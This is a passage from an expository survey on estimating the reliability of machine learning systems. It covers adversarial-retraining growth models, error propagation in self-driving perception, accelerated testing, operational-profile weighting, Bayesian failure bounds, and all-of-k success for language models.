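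That result is believable, since stronger noise should cause more errors, but the prediction test is weak. With 30 rounds, the last 10% is three rounds. If each round adds about the same number of failures, a forecast that is off by 50% for those three rounds misses the final cumulative total by only 5%. Predicting the new failures in each round would be more informative.

Forecasting also requires the covariates' future values. Testers can set the next round's noise level in advance, but they don't know the network's loss or its F1 score, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, until they run the test. The dataset's F1 score covers the same images as the recorded misclassifications, so it is partly a count of those failures. A model that uses it may therefore fit past failures closely without helping to predict the next round.

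The ceiling $\omega$ creates a more fundamental problem because it keeps the Goel-Okumoto assumption that the error rate eventually falls to zero. If a network keeps misclassifying 20% of 10,000 images, it adds 2,000 failures every round and the total never levels off. Thirty rounds of steady improvement could fit the assumption well, but that fit would not be evidence that the error rate eventually reaches zero.

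Faddi and colleagues also modelled *resilience*, the loss and recovery of performance. They modelled accuracy in each round as the previous round's accuracy plus a change that depends on the covariates. The best version was a linear regression with interactions, in which the effect of one covariate could depend on another. Accuracy first fell under attack, then recovered and improved as retraining continued. This model does not assume a finite number of faults, so it is a more natural description of a network whose errors may never disappear.

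### Image order and retraining

This dataset also uses an image's position in the test sequence as the "failure time". Position is a reasonable measure of exposure, since image number 400 is the 400th call to the algorithm, but interpreting the sequence as a history causes problems.

Suppose a fixed network misclassifies 30% of clean images and 80% of attacked ones. If the testers present 5,000 clean images followed by 5,000 attacked ones, the failure intensity jumps from 0.3 to 0.8 failures per image halfway through. If they reverse the order, the same network shows apparent reliability growth. If they shuffle the images, there is no trend, and the average gap between failures is about 1.8 images.

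Shuffling the images and refitting the model is therefore an easy check. If a trend disappears after shuffling, it came from the order of the images. The image index could measure time for video, where neighbouring frames show the same objects and a dirty lens affects all later frames. CIFAR-10 images are unrelated photographs, so their index does not measure time. In this experiment, the round number is a somewhat meaningful measure of time because the network changes between rounds.

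Reliability-growth models assume that a repair removes one fault and doesn't affect the others. Retraining may not fit this assumption, because it can alter every weight in the network, so correcting the error on one image may cause an error on another. Even in conventional software, corrections sometimes introduce new defects, according to the National Academies' *Reliability Growth* (2015).

The experiment also uses the same 10,000 images for the attacks and for retraining. A network could learn those images and make fewer errors on them without getting better at new ones. To check for this, testers would have to attack a separate set of images that they never use for retraining. Both attack methods calculate their noise from the network under attack, so each retraining changes the altered images used in the next round. This conflicts with growth models' assumption of a stable operational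 profile.

So retraining may well repair a model against two known attacks, but the failure counts alone can't show that it would help in ordinary use. Testers should record errors on clean images separately, since the error rates on clean and attacked images may move in the same direction or diverge. In *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems*, Corso, Karamadian and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 500 models and found that designing for one reliability metric doesn't necessarily constrain the others, and that some techniques improved several metrics at once.

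### What 252 runs showed about class balance

In an earlier experiment, in 2021, Lian and colleagues tested how classifiers respond when some classes are rare in the training data or when the mix of classes differs between training and testing. The results, which Zheng and colleagues include in their repository, showed how much a single score can hide. The data were biological records rather than images, but unbalanced classes are just as common in image collections.

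Lian and colleagues compared a convolutional network with XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. They resampled two datasets, each with three equally common classes, to vary the class proportions. The proportions must add up to one, so the experimenters couldn't vary each independently and used a modified *simplex centroid design*. The standard design for three components has seven mixtures: each component alone, each pair in equal parts, and all three in equal parts. The experimenters tested the algorithms in three scenarios: balanced test data, test data with the same imbalance as the training data, and test data with the imbalance reversed. Seven mixtures, three scenarios, two algorithms, two datasets and three repetitions would account for the study's 252 runs.

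For each class, Lian and colleagues measured the *area under the curve* (AUC), which is the chance that the classifier gives a higher score to a random member of the class than to a random non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. They analysed the mean of the three AUCs and the logarithm of their standard deviation. The standard deviation can reveal poor performance on one class that the mean hides. For example, AUCs of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6 have the same mean as AUCs of 0.81, 0.80 and 0.79, but the standard deviation is 0.17 in the first case and 0.01 in the second.

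They then fitted a regression that let the effect of each class proportion differ between algorithms and datasets. With balanced test data, the contours of predicted mean AUC on the bone marrow cell dataset run from 0.50 to 0.85 for the network and from 0.76 to 0.96 for XGBoost, depending on the training mixture. XGBoost did better on both datasets. Balanced training generally gave higher scores, although both algorithms did best on the bone marrow data with a larger share of the third class.

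The ranking of two older algorithms on two small problems is now mainly of historical interest. The experimental design is still useful because it shows how performance varies across conditions that testers chose in advance. It does not give a failure rate in use, because the experiment does not measure how often each mixture would occur.

### Errors that spread between perception modules

In a self-driving car, one module's output is the next module's input, so a mistake in one can cause mistakes in later ones, whereas a classifier's mistake ends with a wrong label. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study this process in *A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation*. The first author is Fenglian Pan, not the Rong Pan who reanalysed the California data.

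The modeled perception system has a camera and a LiDAR sensor, which measures distances with laser pulses. One module detects objects in the camera's two-dimensional images, another detects them in the LiDAR's three-dimensional points, and a localization module combines the two results to locate each object. An error is *primary* if it comes from the module itself, as when the module misses a car in a clear picture, and *propagated* if it results from bad input, as when noise in the picture hides the car. The log doesn't distinguish between the two kinds.

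Road testing yields few such records. Pan, Zhang and colleagues point out that rare system failures can take hundreds of millions of miles to collect, so they use a driving simulator with an *error injector*. The injector intercepts messages between modules, adds random noise to an image or deletes some LiDAR points, and passes the damaged message on. Testers choose the module, time and probability of each injection.

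The group's 2024 dataset, which Zheng and colleagues distribute, contains seven 20-second driving scenarios. One has clear weather, and the other six have constant or intermittent snow, rain or fog. Testers injected errors throughout the scenario in one setting and only in the last ten seconds in the other.

The 2026 model writes the intensity of errors in module $m$ as

$$\lambda_m(t) = \lambda_m^0 + \sum_{n}\;\sum_{t_{n,j} < t} \alpha_{mn}\, e^{-\beta_{mn}\,(t - t_{n,j})}.$$

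Here $\lambda_m^0$ is the module's own constant error rate, and the sums run over all earlier errors $t_{n,j}$ in each module $n$ of the preceding stage. Each error immediately raises the intensity by $\alpha_{mn}$, and the effect fades at rate $\beta_{mn}$ as newer sensor data arrive. If $\alpha_{mn} = 0$, errors in module $n$ don't affect module $m$.

Suppose the localization module makes 0.1 errors per second by itself, and each object the camera module misses adds 0.5 to this rate, an increase that decays exponentially at a rate of 2 per second. After one miss, the intensity jumps to 0.6, then falls to about 0.28 after half a second. Each missed object causes an average of $\alpha/\beta = 0.25$ extra localization errors. If the camera module misses 0.4 objects per second, it causes 0.1 localization errors per second, which is half the total of 0.2. An ordinary Poisson model of the localization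 log would give the correct total but would not show that half of those errors began in the camera module.

Pan, Zhang and colleagues estimate the parameters iteratively. Each iteration calculates the probability that each error was primary or came from a particular earlier error, then updates the rates to match. The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of errors, so they divide the record into shorter windows and consider only pairs within the same window. This reduces computation, but very short windows exclude real effects between errors and make the estimate of $\alpha$ too small.

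Zheng and colleagues report that the 2024 version of the triggering model predicted errors with a lower mean absolute error than either a Poisson process with constant intensity or an ordinary non-homogeneous Poisson process (NHPP). This supports modelling the dependence on upstream errors, but the comparison favoured the triggering model because the testers deliberately corrupted the inputs of upstream modules and neither of the other models used information about upstream errors. An NHPP with recent upstream errors as a covariate would be a stronger baseline.

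The constant $\lambda_m^0$ is also questionable. Pan, Zhang and colleagues justify it by the strict safety standards for vehicle software, but a standard can't keep the error rate constant when fog comes and goes. If fog causes mistakes in both the camera and localization modules and the model leaves it out, errors that share a cause will look like errors that spread from one module to the other. Testers can check for this with injection, because they know when they damaged an input and can randomize the timing. If localization errors rise just after random injections and not at other times, the weather can't be the explanation.

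### Accelerated tests and the missing law

Error injection is a form of accelerated testing because it produces in seconds what might take months to occur on the road. Pan, Hong and Xie adopt three categories from the earlier overview by Hong and colleagues. The last column of the table below gives the condition for applying each kind of result to normal use.

| Acceleration | Example for a vision system | Condition |
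|---|---|---|
| Use rate | Processing a month of images in an hour | Failures depend on the number of images and not on elapsed time |
| Input data | Adversarial noise, injected errors or unbalanced classes | A known relation links failures on altered inputs to failures on ordinary ones |
| Environment | Simulated fog or snow | The simulation resembles real conditions, and testers know how common those conditions are |

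Use-rate acceleration is the simplest to interpret. Reliability engineers define an *acceleration factor* $AF$ as normal life divided by life under test. If $F_s(t)$ is the share of units that fail by time $t$ in the test, the share in normal use is

$$F_0(t) = F_s\!\left(\frac{t}{AF}\right).$$

A camera system that normally sorts 1,000 images a day but sorts 100,000 a day in the laboratory has an acceleration factor of 100, so ten days of testing represent 1,000 days of use. The test takes less time but needs just as many images, and it won't reveal failures that depend on the seasons or on dust collecting on the lens.

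For heat, engineers have a law. The Arrhenius equation gives the rate $r$ of a chemical reaction at absolute temperature $T$ as

$$r = A\,e^{-E_a/(kT)},$$

where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant, and the constant $A$ and the activation energy $E_a$ depend on the reaction. The acceleration factor between normal temperature $T_0$ and test temperature $T_s$ is the ratio of the two rates:

$$AF = \exp\!\left[\frac{E_a}{k}\left(\frac{1}{T_0} - \frac{1}{T_s}\right)\right].$$

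With an activation energy of 0.7 electronvolts, a part that normally runs at 40°C ages about 65 times as fast at 100°C. A thousand hours at 100°C therefore equal more than seven years of normal use. The estimate holds only if the same reaction causes failure at both temperatures. Engineers can test at several temperatures to see whether the results follow the predicted curve.

No comparable law is established for adversarial noise. Heat speeds up a process already under way in the part, whereas an adversarial attack uses the network's gradients to search for an input that ordinary cameras may never produce. Doubling $\varepsilon$ does not make the network's normal failures occur twice as fast. Two networks could both fail on 40% of attacked images even though one misclassifies 1 in 100 ordinary images and the other misclassifies 1 in 10,000.

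A law of this kind would need evidence that networks fail on attacked and ordinary images for the same reasons, and that the relation holds across noise levels and networks. Researchers could test it by measuring failures at several high noise levels, using them to predict the rate at zero noise, and comparing that prediction with the error rate on clean images. Clean errors are easy to count when they make up 30% of the total, so researchers could test a proposed law on such cases first. It would be most useful for systems whose ordinary failures are too rare to count.

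Recent work has not filled the gap. In 2025, Zheng and colleagues presented the acceleration factor and the Arrhenius equation, then described error injection and adversarial attacks as ways to accelerate tests through the input data, but they gave no equation linking noise to lifetime under normal conditions. In 2026, Pan, Hong and Xie wrote that the meaning of stress needs to be reinterpreted for AI. They give accelerated tests the more modest purpose of characterizing how a system degrades and verifying that its operators can detect, contain and recover from failures. This does not require extrapolating the results to normal conditions.

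The error-propagation model partly avoids this problem. Injection makes upstream errors more frequent, but the model uses the average number of downstream errors that each one causes, $\alpha/\beta$. In the example above, that was 0.25 localization errors per missed object. If road tests found one missed object per 1,000 seconds, the expected rate of propagated errors would be 0.00025 per second, however many errors the testers had injected. This calculation assumes that injected damage has the same effect as natural damage. Pan, Zhang and colleagues propose setting the injection probabilities from real road tests, which would make the frequency of errors more realistic but not necessarily their form.

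Another approach weights laboratory results by how often each condition occurs in use. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) presents a model for classifiers that combines these frequencies, called the operational profile, with evidence from robustness verification, which checks whether small changes to an input alter the answer. For example, if a classifier fails on 0.1% of clear images and 4% of foggy ones, and fog appears in 5% of images, the overall failure probability is $0.95 \times 0.001 + 0.05 \times 0.04$, or about 0.3%. Testers can measure both failure rates in a laboratory, but they need a sample of real use to estimate how often fog appears.

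## Estimating failure probability from a sample of real use

If testers draw inputs at random from actual operation and judge every output, the share of failures directly estimates the failure probability. They don't need a law relating failure rates under stress to those under normal conditions. But estimating the probability of rare failures requires very large samples, and there may be no records of real use to draw from before a system goes into service.

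### Finding faults and estimating reliability

Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, distinguishes *debug testing* from *acceptance testing*. In debug testing, testers choose inputs that are likely to make a system fail so that they can repair it. To estimate how often users will encounter a failure, they need acceptance testing, which uses inputs in the proportions that users supply. Zhao compares the two with driving practice and a driving test. An instructor makes a learner repeat the manoeuvres that go badly, so the mistakes in a lesson greatly overstate how often the learner errs on an ordinary drive.

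E. N. Adams's 1984 study of nine large IBM software products is the classic evidence that the two purposes differ. About a third of the faults each surfaced, on average, once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Such a fault can come to light because many customers run the same product. Across 5,000 installations, it appears about once a year, although any one customer will probably never see it.

In Zhao's example, removing 100 faults that each surface once every 5,000 years lowers a customer's failure rate by $100/5000 = 0.02$ failures per year. Removing a single fault that surfaces every five years lowers it by 0.2, ten times as much. Adams concluded that most of the benefit of preventive repair comes from a small number of high-rate defects found early.

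A list of 200 prompts that make a chatbot fail helps its developers but doesn't show how often customers encounter a failure. For the same reason, Zhao considers difficult, curated benchmarks closer to debug testing, but accepts that a benchmark can support a reliability estimate if someone justifies the link between its tasks and actual use.

### Weighting failures by use

The link is the operational profile. Let $P(x)$ be the probability that the next demand is $x$, and let $F(x)$ be 1 if the system fails on $x$ and 0 if it doesn't. The probability of failure per demand is then

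$$p = \sum_x P(x)\,F(x).$$

If a system sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails on the same demand, as a language model can, $F(x)$ becomes the probability that it fails on that demand. Nobody can list every possible demand, so analysts apply the formula to classes of demand, such as clear and foggy images.

An office printer's jobs might be 80% letters, 15% address labels and 5% photographs. If it fails on 0.1% of letters, 2% of labels and 1% of photographs, its overall failure probability is $0.0008 + 0.003 + 0.0005$, or 0.43%. In an office that prints 80% labels, 15% letters and 5% photographs, the same printer would fail on about 1.7% of jobs.

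The formula also lets testers pursue both purposes at once. They can test failure-prone inputs more often than users would supply them and then correct for having done so. If testers draw input $x$ with probability $q(x)$ and test $n$ inputs, the corrected estimate is

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F(x_i)\,\frac{P(x_i)}{q(x_i)}.$$

If testers choose an input ten times as often as users do, it counts for a tenth as much in the estimate of failure probability. Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2021) developed a sampling method for neural networks that weights inputs this way. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) report in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* that the method samples from an operational dataset, using auxiliary information about which inputs the network is likely to misclassify. They say it gives an unbiased estimate while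 exposing as many misclassifications as possible. Earlier, Li and colleagues (2019) used stratified sampling to get more precision from operational tests.

Suppose a network has low confidence in its answers for 10% of the images it receives and gets 20% of those wrong. It has high confidence for the other 90% and gets 0.5% of those wrong. Its true failure probability is $0.1 \times 0.2 + 0.9 \times 0.005$, or 2.45%. The testers can afford to have people label 500 images.

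| Unsure / confident images labelled | Errors found, on average | Standard error of the corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|
| About 50 / 450 (simple random sample) | 12 | 0.7 percentage points |
| 250 / 250 | 51 | 0.5 percentage points |
| 490 / 10 | 98 | 2.0 percentage points |

An even split finds four times as many errors as a simple random sample and gives a more precise estimate. Without the correction, the testers would report an error rate of about 10%. The last design finds the most errors but estimates reliability poorly, because ten images represent 90% of the traffic. If the testers had labelled no confident images, weighting could not have corrected for the omission, as Zhao warns in the 2026 paper.

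### What a run without failures shows

Suppose that testers draw $n$ independent demands from the operational profile and see no failure. If the failure probability were $p$, the chance of this result would be $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

For a bound of 1 in 1,000, $n$ is 2,995, and for 1 in a million it is about 3 million. If the testers see one failure, they need about 4,740 demands in total to claim the bound of 1 in 1,000.

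The 95% means that a system that fails once in 1,000 demands would pass this test only 5% of the time, and a worse system would pass less often. It doesn't mean that the system has a 95% chance of failing less than once in 1,000 demands. That chance also depends on what the testers had reason to believe before the test.

Collecting enough requests is often easier than judging the outputs. A service with 10,000 requests a day receives 3 million in 300 days, but at one minute each, a person would need about 25 working years to judge 3 million outputs. If the judge, whether a person or a program, misses failures, the upper bound on failure probability will be too low. It will also be too low if the sampled requests resemble each other more than future ones will, since 3,000 near-copies of one question provide little more evidence than a single copy.

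Safety engineers use the same kind of calculation. An annex to IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, lists the number of failure-free demands or operating hours needed to qualify existing software. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that this annex is informative, meaning it is not binding, and that the standard itself describes ultra-high reliability as difficult to demonstrate this way.

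### The limits of testing and a Bayesian reply

*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) is the best-known statement of that difficulty. It begins with the requirement that civil airliners have fewer than $10^{-9}$ catastrophic failure conditions per hour, a figure that formally excludes software faults. If the same figure were applied to software, the bound above would require 3 billion hours of operation without such a failure, or about 340,000 years. A thousand copies running continuously would still need 340 years, during which nobody could change the program.

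Littlewood and Strigini argued that engineers often cannot show that a system meets requirements at this level before it enters service, even when it may meet them. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, written 20 years later, lists the kinds of evidence they had examined: reliability growth models, testing of an unchanged system, models of redundant designs, and arguments from good engineering practice. Each ran into limits as the requirement became stricter.

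Bayesian inference makes the problem plain. It starts from a *prior*, a probability distribution that represents what an assessor believes about $p$ before testing, and updates it with the results to give a *posterior*. Suppose that the assessor considers every value of $p$ equally likely and then sees $n$ demands without a failure. The probability that the next $n$ demands are also free of failures is

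$$\frac{n+1}{2n+1} \approx \frac{1}{2}.$$

If a system has performed well over a number of demands, whether a thousand or a billion, there is an even chance that it will perform well over the same number again. The chance that it will perform well over many times that number is much lower.

Littlewood later worked with Bishop and others on *conservative Bayesian inference*, which lets an assessor add other evidence without pretending to have a complete prior. The assessor states only what they can defend, and the method then searches every prior that agrees with the statement for the one that gives the worst prediction. For example, an assessor might judge from the design and its verification that there is a probability $\theta$ that the program has no relevant fault and will never fail. In the worst case, the rest of the probability sits at a single value of $p$. With $s = (1-p)^n$, the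 chance that $n$ more demands succeed after $n$ successes is

$$\frac{\theta + (1-\theta)s^2}{\theta + (1-\theta)s}.$$

At $\theta = 0.5$ this never falls below 83%, whatever the value of $p$. The prior statement also reduces the testing needed. An assessor with $\theta = 0.9$ can be 95% sure that $p$ is at most 1 in 1,000 after about 750 failure-free demands, even under the least favourable prior.

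The improvement is only as good as the evidence behind $\theta$. A formal proof may justify a substantial probability of perfection for a small protection program, but that probability is zero for an image classifier that gets 2% of its test images wrong. Zhao and colleagues say that the prior knowledge these methods need is hard to obtain for deep learning. An assessor could instead state a probability that $p$ is below some small positive value, but that also needs justification from outside the tests.

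For safety-critical software, Bishop instead proposes accounting for measures outside the program that can stop a failure from causing an accident, and for engineers correcting faults once operation reveals them. If only one failure in 100 leads to an accident, a bound of 1 in 10,000 on the probability of failure becomes a bound of 1 in a million on the probability of an accident. This supports a stronger claim about safety but not about reliability, because users still experience every failure.

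### Dividing the input space into cells

Zhao and colleagues tried to reduce the labelling needed for image classifiers. Their method divides the space of possible inputs into small cells, estimates how often the classifier errs in each, and weights the cells by use:

$$\lambda = \sum_{i=1}^{m} Op_i\,\lambda_i.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the probability of misclassifying the next input, $Op_i$ is the share of use that falls in cell $i$, and $\lambda_i$ is the error rate in that cell. The running example, from a Siemens Mobility challenge, has points scattered over a square, each belonging to one of two classes. The points could represent traffic lights, with red and green as the classes.

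1. Find the smallest distance between points with different labels, about 0.00401 in this case, and make the cells slightly narrower than that. Cells 0.004 wide divide the square into 62,500. The method assumes that every input in such a small cell has the same correct label.
2. Smooth the existing data points into a continuous density, and read off each cell's share of use. This step needs no labels.
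3. Give each cell a correct label. If it contains labelled points, use theirs. If they disagree, count every input in the cell as a failure. If it contains no points, use the answer that the classifier itself gives most often there.
4. Draw random inputs within the cell and count how many the classifier gets wrong.
5. Multiply each error rate by the cell's share of use, add the products, and combine the uncertainties into an upper bound.

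The fourth step measures robustness to the correct label, which Zhao and colleagues distinguish from robustness in general. A classifier that answers "dog" to every picture is useless, even though small changes to a picture never change its answer.

They tested the method on three sets of points and on two image collections: MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10.

| Data | Ordinary test error | Average error over cells | Error weighted by use |
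|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Synthetic points, sparse | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| Synthetic points, dense | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |
| MNIST | 2.35% | 10.7% | 3.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.53% | 23.8% | 23.4% |

In the running example, the classifier makes most of its mistakes near the boundary between the classes, where the points are also densest. Weighting by use therefore raises the estimated failure probability from 0.30% to 0.49%.

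The gap between the first and last columns is more troubling. If the test points represent actual use, as the method assumes, both columns estimate the same probability, but they differ almost tenfold for the sparse points. Zhao and colleagues attribute the low cell errors to the classifiers being robust on such simple data. The rule for empty cells probably contributes too. If the classifier is consistently wrong in a region without labelled points, the rule treats its wrong answers as correct and counts no failures there. That would explain why the gap is widest for the sparse data, which leave more cells empty, and narrowest for the dense data. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the rule rests on a strong assumption if the classifier performs very badly in some regions.

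The upper bounds also need checking. For the running example, the published 97.5% bound is 0.4899%, barely above the estimate. The paper's formula gives that figure only if the number listed as a variance is actually a standard deviation. If it is a variance, the bound is about 0.9%.

Real images have too many cells to test them all, because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so dividing each into just two intervals would produce $2^{3072}$ cells. Zhao and colleagues compressed each image to 16 numbers, ranked the resulting cells by use and tested the top 23,000. At 6.74 seconds a cell, that is about 43 hours of computing. They reported no confidence bound for either image collection.

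The CIFAR-10 estimate of 23% is nearly three times the ordinary test error of 8.5% because it includes mistakes on slightly altered images. Which figure is closer to the failure rate in use depends on how often cameras produce such alterations. Zhao and colleagues list this among the unsolved problems, along with estimating the profile of high-dimensional inputs and labelling the cells. The most useful part of their method may be the observation in the second step that operators can use unlabelled records to estimate how often conditions occur, and pay for labelling only to estimate the failure rates.

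### HIP-LLM: a hierarchy of tasks with imprecise priors

Language models allow a coarser division, since people can sort requests into kinds of task. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses this division in a method called HIP-LLM. It defines reliability as the probability that a model succeeds on all of a specified number of future tasks. A model with success probability $p$ on each task therefore has reliability $p^n$ over $n$ independent tasks. The method assumes a fresh session for each task to keep the tasks independent.

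The model groups tasks into *domains*, such as coding and reasoning, and divides each domain into *subdomains*. In the experiments, coding consisted of basic Python problems (MBPP) and data-science problems (DS-1000). Reasoning consisted of yes/no questions about short passages (BoolQ) and multiple-choice reading questions from high-school examinations (RACE-H). Results in one subdomain inform the estimate for the other subdomain in the same domain, but the model treats the two domains as independent.

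For each subdomain $j$, testers count $C_j$ successes in $N_j$ tasks. The prior for its success probability $\theta_j$ is a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1, with mean $\mu$ and strength $\nu$. All subdomains in the domain share $\mu$ and $\nu$. For given values of these, the estimate after testing is

$$\frac{C_j + \mu\nu}{N_j + \nu}.$$

The prior acts like $\nu$ extra tasks with a success rate of $\mu$. If a model succeeds on 12 of 20 tasks in a subdomain, and the rest of the domain gives $\mu = 0.85$ and $\nu = 30$, the estimate is $37.5/50$, or 75%. With 1,200 successes in 2,000 tasks, the estimate would be 60.4%, because the subdomain's own results would far outweigh the prior. Statisticians call this way of combining a subdomain's results with those from the rest of the domain *partial pooling*.

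The analyst doesn't know $\mu$ and $\nu$ either, so HIP-LLM gives them their own priors, $\mu \sim \text{Beta}(a,b)$ and $\nu \sim \text{Gamma}(c,d)$. The method is "imprecise" because the analyst supplies an interval for each of $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$. HIP-LLM repeats the calculation for many combinations of values from these intervals and reports the highest and lowest results as an envelope, which shows how much the conclusion depends on prior opinion.

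Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues give the example of an assessor who expects a success rate of 80% to 90%, with confidence equivalent to 30 to 100 observations. They translate this into $a$ between 8 and 18, $b$ between 2 and 4, $c$ between 3 and 10, and $d = 0.1$. These intervals don't quite match the assessor's expectation, because they allow the prior mean, $a/(a+b)$, to be as low as $8/12$, or 67%. Users should check what the whole set of priors implies before relying on the envelope.

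Finally, HIP-LLM weights the subdomains by use to give a success probability for each domain, then weights the domains to give one for the whole model. This last step has by far the largest effect in the published data. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, correctly answered 90.9% of BoolQ questions and 55.2% of RACE-H questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from Anthropic, scored 90.0% and 84.0%. The table applies two assumed mixes of use to these scores and, for simplicity, leaves out the uncertainty.

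| Mix of BoolQ and RACE-H | GPT-4o, one task | GPT-4o, ten in a row | Sonnet 4.5, one task | Sonnet 4.5, ten in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% / 20% | 83.8% | 17% | 88.8% | 30% |
| 20% / 80% | 62.3% | 0.9% | 85.2% | 20% |

The first entry is $0.8 \times 0.909 + 0.2 \times 0.552$. GPT-4o loses more than 21 percentage points when the mix is reversed, and Sonnet 4.5 loses fewer than four. GPT-4o is slightly better for work made up almost entirely of tasks like those in BoolQ, but Sonnet 4.5 is ahead once tasks like those in RACE-H make up more than about 3% of the work.

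By comparison, the choice of statistical model made little difference. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues simulated a system with a true success probability of 58.60% and estimated it from 1,900 tasks. With the correct weights, a simple model that treated each subdomain separately and used a flat prior missed the true value by 0.78 percentage points. HiBayES, an earlier hierarchical method, missed it by 1.10 points, and HIP-LLM missed it by 0.44 to 1.22 points, depending on the prior. When the weights came from dataset sizes instead of actual use, the simple model's error rose to 1.27 points. HIP-LLM was not consistently more accurate here than the simple model, so the reason to use it is that it shows how uncertainty about the priors affects the estimate.

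Some of HIP-LLM's published results are inconsistent. In a larger simulation, its median estimates fall below the lower end of the 90% interval in two of three settings, which is impossible. The paper also describes GPT-4o as a close second among four models, with a success probability of at least 80%, but the reported scores and weights put it last at about 68%. The worked example above depends only on the reported scores and simple arithmetic, but anyone using the envelopes should recalculate them from the public code.

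Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues used placeholder weights proportional to the size of each benchmark, which gave reasoning 85% of the total and coding 15%. They say this choice only demonstrates the method and doesn't solve the problem of finding out what people ask. An operator who later obtains usage records can replace the weights and keep the test results.

### Different users and different wording

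Zhao, who also worked on HIP-LLM and led the study of cells, extends the point about weights in the 2026 paper, arguing that a language model has no single reliability. Its probability of failure depends on what users ask, how they ask it, and what answers they would accept. A terse reply may satisfy an engineer but fail a customer who needs an explanation, so the same request can have different failure rates for the two groups.

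This goes further than a change of weights. HIP-LLM can apply one set of test results to many groups of users, provided the failure rate within each kind of task is the same for all of them. Differences in wording may break that condition. Zhao uses *local probabilistic robustness* for the probability that a system meets the requirement across all the ways in which users might express one demand. For user group $u$, let $P_u(d)$ be the share of demand $d$, and let $K_u(x \mid d)$ be the share of those users who express it as input $x$. If $f_u(x)$ is the probability of failure on that input, by the group's own requirements, then

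$$p_u = \sum_d P_u(d) \sum_x K_u(x \mid d)\, f_u(x).$$

A pocket calculator can be built to ignore the spaces in "17 + 25", but a language model's answer may change with the format of the prompt. In tests where the prompt included a few worked examples, Sclar and colleagues found that changing its format without changing its meaning could shift the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an older model from Meta, by as much as 76 percentage points. Zhao notes that estimating the effect of format in operation requires knowing which formats people use and how often.

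Suppose a support chatbot fails on 1% of billing questions written as full sentences and 11% of the same questions written in fragments. If 30% of customers write in fragments, the failure rate is $0.7 \times 1\% + 0.3 \times 11\%$, or 4%. If 90% do, it is 10%. A test that uses only full sentences would give 1% in both cases. Adding paraphrases generated by another model isn't enough to correct this, because they show what people could write but not how often they write it. A random sample of real requests already contains the users' own wording, so adjusting its failure rate for wording would count the effect twice.

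Zhao proposes that a practical reliability claim should specify the users, the service version, the unit of use, the severity of failure and the required confidence. In Zhao's example, a company accepts a chatbot for billing disputes only if the 95% upper bound on serious failures, such as materially wrong advice, is below 2.5% of conversations. The hypothetical result is an estimate of 1.8% with an upper bound of 2.9%, so the evidence doesn't support acceptance, although the true rate may well be below 2.5%.

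Twelve failures in 667 independent conversations would produce roughly those figures. If the failure rate stayed at 1.8%, about 1,450 conversations would bring the upper bound below 2.5%. A company could collect and review that many, but supporting a claimed failure rate of 1 in a million would require millions.

Dividing users into more groups increases the number of conversations needed. Supporting a separate claim for each of twenty groups would take about 29,000 conversations if evidence from one group couldn't be used for another. Partial pooling can reduce this number, but it assumes that the groups are similar, which is partly what the assessment is meant to find out. Zhao recommends hierarchical models for small groups, and ranges of plausible profiles when exact frequencies can't be justified. If privacy rules or sparse data make it impossible to choose between several explanations,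 the right result may be a wide bound or a statement that the evidence doesn't support the claim.

Zhao presents this as a research programme, and nobody has yet validated it as a whole. The billing example contains no deployment data, and the programme covers language-model services rather than agents, whose actions can change the conditions for later tasks. To validate it, researchers would need to estimate a profile and a failure rate from one period of use, predict the failures in a later period, and check how often the true rate falls within the stated bounds. Some checks could use simulated systems with known failure rates, but only later records from real users can show whether the estimated profile still holds.

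## Repeated runs and long conversations with language models and agents

A language model's failure rate on single requests is not enough to predict its performance over a series of them. Some requests are harder than others, so repeated attempts at the same one tend to have the same outcome. In a long conversation, one mistake can also lead to another. Both effects make failures cluster, which changes the chance of an unbroken run of successes and reduces the evidence a large test provides.

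### All-of-k success

*All-of-k success* is the probability that a system succeeds on all $k$ attempts at the same task when it starts afresh each time. If $p_i$ is the chance of success on task $i$ and there are $T$ tasks, the average is

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} p_i^{\,k}.$$

Researchers often call the probability that all $k$ attempts succeed pass^k, and contrast it with pass@k, the probability that at least one succeeds. Pass@k is useful to a programmer who can test ten versions of a program and keep one that works. An airline that wants its chatbot to give every customer the correct refund answer needs to know pass^k instead, and Pan and colleagues recommend reporting it for AI systems.

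All three systems below succeed on 90% of single attempts.

| Chance of success on each task | Eight attempts at one task all succeed | Eight tasks drawn at random all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% on every task | 43% | 43% |
| 100% on half the tasks, 80% on the other half | 58% | 43% |
| 100% on nine tasks in ten, 0% on the tenth | 90% | 43% |

The second row averages $1^8 = 1$ and $0.8^8 \approx 0.17$. When the average success rate is 90%, the chance that all eight runs of a task succeed can range from 43% to 90%, depending on how much the tasks differ. The last column doesn't change, because each new task is drawn independently from the same mix and so has a 90% chance of success. An operator therefore has to decide whether the concern is many customers repeating one request or one customer making many different requests.

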